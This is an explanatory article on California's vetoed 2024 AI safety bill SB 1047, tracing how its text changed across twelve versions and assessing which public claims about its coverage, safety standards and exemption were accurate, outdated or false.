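# Disputed and inaccurate claims about what California's SB 1047 would do

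## What SB 1047 was and how its text changed

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. It aimed to prevent a few kinds of catastrophe, such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing hundreds of millions of dollars in damage to critical infrastructure.

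The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the article on the act in Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so none of its provisions took effect. His concerns included which models it covered, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported. According to the same Assembly committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Newsom then convened a working group on how to regulate the largest models, and in 2025 Wiener introduced a different bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

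People argued about SB 1047 for most of 2024, and much of what they said did not match the bill's text, partly because the text kept changing. The legislature published twelve versions in seven months.

### What a developer would have had to do

The final text is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Legislature enrolled it on 3 September, producing the official copy that goes to the governor. A developer would have met its duties in roughly this order.

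The bill's duties applied only to developers of a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of the training run. Developers had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, based on average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. A company that spent $40 million training a model from scratch had no duties for that model, however capable it turned out to be. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, could also create a covered model if the starting model was itself covered and the extra training was large enough. From 2027, a state agency could change the FLOP thresholds by regulation.

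Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol showing how it would take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which the bill called "critical harm". It then had to follow the protocol, put named senior staff in charge of it, review it every year, and publish a copy. The developer could black out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal. It also had to protect the model against theft and misuse.

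The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, including how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone would later modify the model. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to record the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The developer made that judgment without needing a state official's approval in advance, and was accountable for it afterwards.

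Before training began, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Opponents called this the kill switch.

After releasing a model, the developer had to report any safety incident, such as theft of the model, to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. Within 30 days of first release, and every year after that, it had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 1 January 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish the auditor's report, again with sensitive parts blacked out.

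The bill made the Attorney General responsible for enforcement, with the power to bring a civil lawsuit. If a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

The bill would also have required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would have barred developers from punishing employees who took safety concerns to the state. A consortium would have drawn up plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funded it.

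### Who made the claims

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill and spent the summer defending it in letters and interviews. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm usually known as a16z, and Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and trains very young companies, led much of the opposition.

Several individuals also appear repeatedly. Dean Ball, a policy researcher with a newsletter on AI governance, criticised the bill early and in detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, went through the text line by line and broadly supported the bill, though he complained about the drafting. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, opposed it in the press in August. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the education company Coursera, argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI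 rather than the underlying models.

### The twelve versions

LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on a site that tracks legislation, lists every version with its date:

- 7 February: Wiener introduces the bill.
- 20 March, 8 April, 16 April, 30 April and 16 May: the Senate amends it.
- 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August: the Assembly amends it.
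- 3 September: the legislature enrols it. It went to the governor on 9 September, and the veto followed on 29 September.

The table compares six disputed provisions. The April column follows the California Legislature's text of 16 April, and the middle column follows its texts of 5 June and 3 July, with a note where those two differ. The final column applies to both 22 August and 3 September, because the Legislature did not amend the bill between those dates.

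| Provision | April | June/July | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance; no cost floor | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million; July adds fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 FLOP | As July, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capability to gain an exemption; otherwise reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
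| Certification | Yearly, under penalty of perjury | Yearly, under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement; no perjury wording |
| Shutdown | All copies in a person's custody, control or possession | June: copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster. July: the covered model, plus derivatives the developer controls | Training, plus models and derivatives the developer controls |
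| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labor | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Same caps, but only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| State office | Frontier Model Division | June: the Division. July: the Division under a five-member Board | No Division; a nine-member Board |

The biggest structural change was the removal of an exemption for developers who could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning a model's ability to make one of the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. Under the 8 April version, every developer of a covered model had to consider before training whether it could rule out such a capability. A developer who could do so made a "positive safety determination" and was exempt from most of the other duties. On 16 April the Senate renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The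 exemption was still in the bill on 5 June. The Assembly's privacy committee took up amendments to drop it at a hearing on 18 June, and it was gone by 3 July. The bill then had a single set of duties for every covered model, all aimed at preventing critical harm.

The June and July changes addressed much of the criticism. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a June report by a company that follows state legislation, described Wiener's changes as a response to industry concerns. The $100 million floor dates from 5 June. Until then, the bill could also cover a model that would probably perform about as well as a 2024 model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer with cheaper and better methods might have trained a covered model on a much smaller budget.

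The Assembly made the last large round of changes in August. It removed the Frontier Model Division, the state office that was to receive certifications and issue guidance, and directed developers' reports to the Attorney General. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the perjury wording. It also deleted a section that would have required developers to publish a uniform price list for access to their models, so the final text skips from section 22604 to section 22606.

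But some amendments made the bill stricter for developers. The final text moved the first yearly audit up to 2026, from 2028 in the 3 July text. The July text required a developer only to give its protocol to the Division, whereas the final text required it to publish a redacted copy. A claim that the legislature steadily weakened the bill would be mostly right about the safety standard and the penalties but wrong about disclosure.

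### Finding the text in print on a given day

To check a claim about the bill fairly, a reader needs the latest version that the legislature had officially published by the day of the claim. For a blog post from 1 July, that is the 20 June text. For one from 15 August, it is the 3 July text, because the Assembly published nothing new for the 47 days between 3 July and 19 August, when much of the public campaign over the bill took place. The legislature's website keeps all the versions and can show two of them side by side.

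The rule is harder to apply around committee hearings, when lawmakers may have agreed on changes that haven't been published yet. The privacy committee's analysis for 18 June described the bill as amended on 5 June and "as proposed to be amended", but the new text appeared only on 20 June. Someone who wrote about the bill on 19 June could have meant either version. The text in print that day was still the 5 June version, but a careful reader would check whether the writer was discussing the proposed amendments and had said so.

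Many people also misread amended versions of the bill. The legislature's site shows these as redlines, with deleted words struck through and added words in a different style. When someone copies the page into a plain document, or a website scrapes it, the styling often disappears but all the words stay, so the deleted and added text run together as if both were in force.

On 8 April the bill was titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. The Senate changed "Systems" to "Models", but a plain copy of the 16 April text includes both words and reads "Systems Models Act". The extra word in the title is harmless, but the same copy also says a developer "shall may" determine whether a model qualifies for the exemption. "Shall" would make that step compulsory, while "may" makes it optional. The Senate kept "may", but the plain copy doesn't show which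 word was deleted.

The 5 June text is worse because the old and new wording run together in the safety standard. In a plain copy, the exemption applies if a developer "can reasonably exclude the possibility provide reasonable assurance" that a model lacks a hazardous capability. The second standard replaced the first, so a reader who quoted only the first half would have quoted words that the Assembly had just struck out. That copy also includes the full text of the old performance test for covered models, right after the definition that replaced it.

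Whole deleted sections can reappear this way. LegiScan's plain copy of the 3 July text prints the old enforcement section and, further down, the new one. Under the old section, courts could not award damages for violations before July 2025. The new section has no such limit. Anyone who read only the old section would have described a grace period that no longer existed.

In these copies, a deleted paragraph often has no space after its number or letter, so "(a)If" marks deleted text and "(a) The" marks text still in the bill. This is a quirk of the copying, and it doesn't help identify single deleted words inside a sentence. Opening the next version is a more reliable check. Each redline marks only the changes from the version just before it, so words that the legislature deleted on 3 July do not appear in the text of 19 August.

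In a footnote to its analysis of the 20 March text, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that words meant for removal were still in the definition of a covered model. On 8 April the Senate struck the phrase "in 2024" from that definition.

### Four verdicts on a claim

Once the right text is in hand, a disputed claim about the bill gets one of four verdicts.

A claim is *false on the text* if the bill's text on the day the claim was made contradicts it or contains nothing that could support it. For example, a claim in September 2024 that developers would have a week to report a safety incident would be false on the text, because the final version gave them 72 hours, as did the versions of 16 April, 5 June and 3 July.

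*A fair reading of unclear text* is a claim that a careful person could draw from ambiguous words, even if the drafters meant something else. One example is the slip in the March definition, which covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". A reader could reasonably have concluded that a model trained in 2025 would fall outside this part of the definition.

A claim is *out of date* if it was true of an earlier version of the bill but no longer true when someone made it. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's regulations, had five members in the 3 July text and nine in the enrolled bill. The claim that the board would have five members was therefore accurate on 10 July but out of date on 10 September. A claim can be out of date whether or not the speaker knew about the change.

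*A prediction* is a claim about what would have happened if the bill had become law, and the text alone can't settle it. The bill required yearly audits, but whether they would have caught anything, or been worth their cost, depends on what the auditors, prices and models would have been. A prediction can still be well or badly supported, but the evidence has to come from outside the bill.

One sentence can make two claims that have to be judged separately. For example, "Audits start in 2028 and will drive developers out of the state", written in September 2024, combines an outdated audit date with a prediction about developers.

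## Which developers and models were covered

Throughout 2024, opponents warned that SB 1047 would burden startups, university researchers and people who write ordinary software. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a fact-check published by the Brookings think tank two days before the veto, called this potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. Brookings was right about nearly all of it for the versions from June onward. The April version did give startups reason to worry, and opponents still had one valid point about fine-tuning under the July version.

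A company had a developer's duties under the bill only if its model was a covered model and the company met the definition of "developer". Both definitions changed during the year, but the bill never had a rule about a company's size, age or revenue.

### The April threshold

Before June 2024, a model could be covered whatever it cost to train, based on either its FLOP count or its expected performance. Under the 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model qualified on performance if people could reasonably expect it to have "similar or greater performance" compared with a 2024 model above the FLOP threshold, judged by benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

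The performance route made the worry about startups a serious one, because its benchmark stayed fixed at 2024 while training methods kept improving, so the computing power needed to reach it would shrink every year. If, for illustration, better methods cut the requirement to a third of the previous year's level each year, and 10^26 FLOP cost $139 million in 2024 (the working for that figure is below), then matching a 2024 frontier model would have cost about $46 million in 2025, $15 million in 2026 and $5 million in 2027. Each of these models would have been covered, and many small companies can spend $5 million on a training run.

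A critic writing in From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, objected that the benchmarks were unspecified and called the threshold a moving target that would reach more companies every year. That was a fair reading of unclear text, since the Legislature had not named any benchmarks or settled how many a model had to match. Wiener had written in an open letter that he meant to regulate only large, well-resourced developers, but the April definition did not limit the bill to them.

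A small company could have exempted its model by making a positive safety determination, the early form of the exemption, if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than an already exempt model and had no greater general capability. It could also have compared its model with an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. To claim the exemption, the company would have had to file a certification under penalty of perjury.

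### The cost floor and the fine-tuning rule

In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, the Assembly removed the performance test and added the $100 million floor to the computing-power test. After that, a model could fall outside the bill because better methods reduced the computing power needed to train it. A developer who matched a 2024 frontier model with a tenth of the computing power would have had no covered model and no duties under the bill.

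Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published on 19 June 2024, that models using far less than 10^26 FLOP would soon match the best models of the day, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". That follows from a clause in the April text but not from a fixed count of operations, and the bill had dropped that clause two weeks earlier.

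Midha also asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data, earlier training runs, payments for human feedback and the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. He called these open questions, but the bill's text at the time answered most of them. It counted the market price of the computing power used to train the model, which excluded salaries, data purchases and payments to human raters. Earlier runs were less clear, because the Legislature had not specified whether a failed attempt counted towards the model that followed it. Midha's strongest point concerned the base model. On 5 June the Assembly had added a rule that a model was no longer a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original computing power, but the rule did not specify whose computing power then counted towards the $100 million.

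The text of 20 June dealt with that by adding a separate threshold for fine-tuning, under which anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP had made a new covered model. In its analysis for the 18 June hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time were trained with about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. On that estimate, the fine-tuning threshold was about three times the compute used to train a leading model from scratch.

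The committee itself objected that the fine-tuning threshold was too high. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is 65 million times the second. Ordinary fine-tuning fell far below the threshold, and the committee doubted that the original developer could answer for everything that happened below it.

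For two months the fine-tuning test had no minimum cost, until the August amendments added the $10 million threshold that appeared in the California Legislature's final text. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains a second change to the same rule. A downloaded model might already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning, and the amendment made clear that only a person's own fine-tuning counted towards their total.

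### What a state body could change

Under the final text, the Government Operations Agency could reset the FLOP figures from 2027 but not the dollar figures. Earlier versions gave this power to the Frontier Model Division. If the agency adopted no regulation by the start of 2027, the original FLOP figures would stay in force. The dollar figures would rise with inflation from 2026, and any other change to them would need a new law. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, read the final text the same way. So did Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Guide to SB 1047* told readers below the dollar limits that the law did not apply to them and that only another law could change that.

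While the $100 million cost floor was in place, no regulator could bring a $20 million training run under the bill by lowering the FLOP threshold. But from 20 June until the August amendments, the bill had no such floor for fine-tuning covered models. A startup planning to fine-tune one in 2027 could reasonably fear that the Division would cut the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to something much smaller.

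a16z described this power as having no requirements or guardrails. That was false on the text. According to the committee that drafted the power, any new figure had to reflect technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, and it had to target the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. Those are broad standards, and a regulator could stretch them, but a court could hold it to them.

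### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Whether the $100 million floor excluded a model trained with 10^26 FLOP depended on the price of computing. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, for the training run. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $139 million, so the model would be covered. The floor would exclude it only if the price were below $1.44 an hour, which would bring the cost under $100 million.

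In practice, chips run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates training costs by assuming that Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that developers use 15 to 35 percent of that speed in the main stage of training, and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. The worked example assumed about 40 percent, which is optimistic by that standard. The table also has a row for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs about twice as fast on these chips.

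| Assumptions | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Price per chip-hour at which that cost equals $100 million | Cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, $2.00 an hour | 69 million | $139 million | $1.44 | $42 million |
| Epoch AI, 35% use, $1.50 an hour | 80 million | $120 million | $1.25 | $36 million |
| Epoch AI, 15% use, $3.00 an hour | 187 million | $562 million | $0.53 | $169 million |
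| 8-bit arithmetic, 35% use, $1.50 an hour | 40 million | $60 million | $2.49 | $18 million |

By Epoch AI's standard figures, any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would also have cost more than $100 million, so the two conditions covered much the same models. Only the most efficient developers would have stayed below $100 million. The bill calculated cost at average market prices, so a startup would have had to count free cloud credits at full value, and a company that owned its chips would have had to price them as if it rented them.

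As computing gets cheaper, the dollar threshold, rather than the FLOP threshold, determines which models are covered. In the worked example, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP at $1 an hour and 2.88 × 10^26 at 50 cents, so a model needs more computing to be covered. A coalition letter on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that one company would train a model above the threshold and stay regulated in perpetuity, while a competitor could train a comparable model six months later and avoid regulation. That was accurate on the text, because the bill fixed the cost at the start of training and never revisited it. The six-month interval was a prediction, and in the worked example it required a 28 percent fall in the cost of computing. The privacy committee had accepted the same consequence, noting that the Legislature might have to lower the $100 million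 threshold if cheap 10^26 FLOP models turned out to be dangerous.

The $10 million floor for fine-tuning mainly limited how far the regulator could extend the bill's coverage by lowering the FLOP threshold. Every row in the table puts the cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP well above $10 million, and in the worked example the chip price would have to drop below 48 cents an hour before the floor excluded anyone. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agency could have covered more developers by cutting the threshold to about a quarter, but cutting it further would have covered no one else.

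### Who counted as a developer

The April version of SB 1047 loosely defined a developer as any person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, but it excluded end users and application developers who build on models made by others, among other groups. So even under that version, a startup selling a product that ran on OpenAI's or Meta's model would not have had a developer's duties.

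The privacy committee objected that the list also exempted computing clusters. It asked whether OpenAI would still be a developer if it bought a cluster and trained its next model there. The 20 June text dropped the list and defined a developer as the person who performs the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning above the threshold. Application developers were still protected, because they do no initial training.

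The bill also set narrower duties for two other groups. Operators of computing clusters would have had to run know-your-customer checks. The bill defined a cluster by a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 chips at the H800's peak speed, so the duty would not have applied to a small cloud company. Contractors and subcontractors of a covered developer could not have silenced or punished employees who reported safety concerns, and this rule could have applied even to a ten-person firm labelling data for a large lab.

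### a16z's letter of 2 August

a16z made its fullest case on coverage in a letter to Wiener. The text in print was that of 3 July, and Orrick (2024), a law firm, had already quoted its definition of a covered model for clients on 19 July, with the 10^26 figure and the $100 million floor side by side.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the floor largely meaningless because even early-stage startups had training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". Its evidence was that many AI startups, including several it had backed, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But a funding round pays for much more than the training cost that the bill counted. A startup might raise $150 million and spend $50 million on staff, data and offices, $40 million on experiments and on running its product, and $60 million on its main training run. On the cheaper of Epoch AI's standard rows, $60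 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the compute threshold, so the startup would have no covered model and no developer's duties.

Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had reached the bill's 10^26 FLOP threshold. In July 2024, Foley & Lardner estimated that the largest had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The firm next claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings listed this as a misrepresentation that misconstrued the definition of "developer". That is too harsh on the wording, because on 2 August the fine-tuning test had no dollar floor. Wiener's reply that "only models that cost over $100 million to train" fell under the bill had overlooked that test. But the firm's claim was false if it meant that a cheap fine-tuning job could trigger the law. The job had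 to start from a covered model and use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs tens of millions of dollars on most of the assumptions above.

a16z's claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law" was false under the bill's text. a16z based the claim on the bill's definition of "covered model derivatives", which it noted had no threshold. A slightly modified copy was a derivative, but the duties fell on developers, and a person who tweaks someone else's model has not performed its initial training. The original developer did have to plan for what others might do with its model, but that is a different complaint.

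The letter then quoted the fine-tuning threshold, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and said that at least three existing models already exceeded it: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to models made "by fine-tuning a covered model". The companies had trained all three models from scratch, and no covered model existed to fine-tune, so the correct count was zero.

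a16z projected that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year" from a starting count of three. It cited a jump from fewer than ten models in 2021 to more than forty in 2023. Epoch AI had counted over forty for 2023, but those were models above 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the bill's main threshold. a16z also cited 4.1-fold annual growth in the computing power used to train models. That rate describes the size of training runs and doesn't directly show how many companies can afford the largest ones.

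### Search engines and ordinary software

Y Combinator made its best-known claim about the bill's coverage in a June 2024 open letter signed by roughly 140 startups. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported on the letter on 24 June. According to the passages Wiener quoted in his reply, the letter warned that the "frontier model" designation could plausibly apply to Google's search algorithm or any social media recommendation algorithm, and that courts could easily apply the bill to "even pedestrian software".

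Wiener objected that "frontier model" was not a term in the bill. The objection was weak, because the bill's title included "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models" and its text mentioned a Frontier Model Division, though its duties did depend on the term "covered model". His argument about the thresholds was stronger.

Y Combinator was partly right that the bill defined artificial intelligence too broadly. The definition covered any machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate ...", which includes search engines and arguably spam filters. But a company had duties only if it also had a training run that passed both the FLOP threshold and the $100 million threshold, and training a spam filter costs far less than that. Both thresholds were in the 5 June text as well as that of 20 June.

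The claim that the bill covered ordinary software was false on the text. The hardest case is a recommendation system that a large company retrains every day for years, because the bill had no rule on whether to add those runs together. If a court did, a giant social network might one day have had a covered model, but such a system is far from ordinary software.

a16z used a similar comparison with consumer devices. In its June interview with Midha, the firm's interviewer described the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second" and remarked that a 1990s Macintosh would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. The August letter made the more careful point that 1990s export controls on supercomputers would apply to a modern smartphone, and gave the iPhone 14's speed as 15.8 trillion operations per second. Those controls limited speed, whereas the bill counted the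 total operations in a training run. An iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years of continuous work to reach 10^26.

### Academics

The bill had no exemption for universities. Its definition of "person" listed individuals, companies, associations and other bodies, and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". This covered private universities such as Stanford, but probably not public ones such as the University of California, since "any other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental. The definition would also have covered a group of labs that acted in concert by pooling their chips to train one large model.

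In practice, the threshold excluded universities, students and small labs. A university with 1,000 chips running at the speed in the worked example would need almost eight years to complete 69 million chip-hours. Fei-Fei Li warned in August, as quoted by Brookings, that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model". That was a false description of their own duties under the bill's text, because a student or small lab would not have been a developer of a covered model.

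The bill could still have hurt academics indirectly. Few universities can train a large model, so researchers who want to examine or modify one depend on companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If the bill's duties had led a company such as Meta to withhold a covered model, researchers would have lost access to it even if they had no legal duties themselves. Whether companies would have withheld models can't be determined from the bill's text.

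Models below the threshold could circulate as before, which limited how much was at stake. Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open-weight model on a16z's list, was below it. Even the R Street coalition accepted in its letter that the bill would ban no existing open model, though it predicted that open models near the frontier would be gradually phased out. Researchers who needed the newest and largest models had more to fear from that. It posed little threat to researchers who needed only the previous year's frontier models, particularly once falling prices had brought the cost of training older model sizes below the $100 million floor.

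### How many models have crossed the line

a16z called it a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. The veto means that nobody ever had to comply, but it is possible to check how many models have passed 10^26 FLOP, and whose they were.

The first model above the threshold in the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, six months after the letter. xAI was then less than two years old, which is a fair counterexample to the claim that no startup could ever fall under the bill, though it was also one of the best-funded AI companies in the world. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80) and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model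 Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 81 by the end of 2028, and 148 at the 95th percentile.

The number of models was set to grow fast, as a16z had predicted, but the forecasts give much less support to its claim about startups. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) listed the largest frontier developers by computing power as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Such companies can each train several models above 10^26 FLOP, so the total can rise steeply without any new company joining them. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the bill's threshold, it concentrated on companies such as OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, and looked only briefly at lesser-known developers.

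The forecasts also count models by FLOP alone, without a minimum training cost. Small companies will probably not reach 10^26 FLOP in large numbers until a run of that size is cheap, and the bill would not have covered models that cost less than $100 million to train.

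## How much safety a developer had to show

For companies that did train a covered model, the main dispute was how safe they would have to show it to be. According to Brookings, critics commonly warned that developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that "every possible use" of a model would not cause a catastrophe. No version of the bill required that. The versions published before 5 June came closest, but their strictest wording applied mainly to an optional exemption.

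### The three standards

From February until 5 June, the key phrase was "reasonably exclude the possibility". The bill's 7 February text used it to define the positive safety determination, the early form of the limited duty exemption. To qualify, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes that people might make to the model after training. The bill didn't define "reasonably exclude". The word "reasonably" meant that developers didn't need a mathematical proof, but excluding a possibility is harder than showing that it is unlikely, and a careful reader could have taken the phrase to mean near certainty.

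The February text set a less strict standard for companies without the exemption. Their safety and security protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that their safeguards would prevent critical harms if they did. Critics who quoted only the stricter phrase were describing the condition for being exempt from most of the bill's duties. A company that did not meet it had to carry out those duties.

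On 5 June the Assembly replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", as MultiState reported that month. The amended bill also specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A less noticed edit required a protocol's safeguards to be sufficient to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms, rather than the harms themselves, so a developer could accept some remaining risk.

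The Assembly dropped the exemption later in June but kept reasonable assurance as the standard for the protocol, as Foley & Lardner told clients in July. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved further amendments on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. "Reasonable care" then replaced "reasonable assurance". Under the Legislature's final text, a developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

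The earlier standards concerned how confident a developer could be about its model, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. Brookings judged that reasonable assurance had probably demanded more, but that reasonable care was more predictable because it had hundreds of years of precedent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also thought the August compromises weakened its protections somewhat.

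### How the exemption worked

The procedure below follows the California Legislature's 16 April text, which changed little until the Assembly removed the exemption in June.

1. Before training a covered model, its developer could determine whether the model qualified. Copies and modified versions of other models were not eligible.
2. The developer had to take account of "covered guidance", which meant relevant guidance from the state's Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as well as the practices of companies with comparable models.
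3. It could claim the exemption through the benchmark comparison described earlier, if its model would score below an exempt or plainly safe model on every relevant test.
4. It then had to send the Division a certification of its reasons, under penalty of perjury.
5. If it didn't qualify or didn't apply, it could still train the model, but only after putting the bill's ordinary protections in place.
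6. After training a model without the exemption, it had to test the model's capabilities, and it could claim the exemption at that point if the results were good enough.

A model expected to beat its rivals on even one relevant benchmark could not qualify through the comparison in the third step, so the exemption before training mostly suited companies behind the frontier. The 5 June text made the comparison harder to apply. It still referred to the benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the definition of a covered model, but the Assembly had just deleted every mention of benchmarks from that definition.

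The February text had no rule for a developer that claimed the exemption honestly but turned out to be wrong. By 20 March the bill had a good-faith clause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A developer that made a good-faith error would count as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties. On 16 April the Senate added that an error reported in this way did not make the exemption "unreasonable".

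That addition mattered because a developer could not rely on an unreasonable exemption. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had reached the wrong conclusion because it ignored foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. A risk or weakness was foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, NIST, the Division, or a standards or testing body cited by either agency had identified it by the time the developer released its model.

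The good-faith clause did not cover a company that discovered its mistake six months after training, because the 30-day window had closed. The bill withdrew protection only from unreasonable exemptions, which implies that a company with a reasonable exemption would have stayed protected, but the Legislature did not say so explicitly.

### Whether a developer could train without proof

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made the strongest version of the claim that developers would have to prove a model safe before training it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing on 18 June, quotes the Chamber's argument. The Chamber wrote that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had determined that the model qualified for the exemption. According to the Chamber, this left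 developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

The claim that a developer without the exemption could not train a model was false under the bill's text. The 5 June version required such a developer to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow the guidance, and write and carry out a protocol before training. It also required the developer to test the model "upon completion of the training", which would have had no purpose if the developer could not train it.

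The committee nevertheless treated the complaint that the bill was too strict as sound. It agreed that asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing, and it also thought it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a bill that used size as a sign of risk. It therefore removed the exemption, which was the only way around the bill's main duties.

Until the June amendments, one clause did restrict training. It barred a developer without the exemption from starting if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A company therefore had to judge the risk of a model it had not yet built. But the clause allowed any risk that was not unreasonable, and a company could take its safeguards into account. The amendments deleted the clause, and under the final text a developer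 did not have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable until just before it used or released the model.

### "Every possible use"

Fei-Fei Li's August complaint that developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model" was false for covered developers as well as for the students and small firms she had in mind. The bill addressed a short list of catastrophes, so developers did not have to anticipate or assess uses such as cheating on homework or writing libellous reviews.

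A developer did have to consider how other people might change its model. The spring versions were the most demanding on this point, because their definition of a hazardous capability included one that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. They also required a developer to adopt "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to "prevent an individual from being able to use" a hazardous capability to cause a critical harm. Some critics seem to have read this clause as if it lacked the word "reasonable", which would make it a guarantee.

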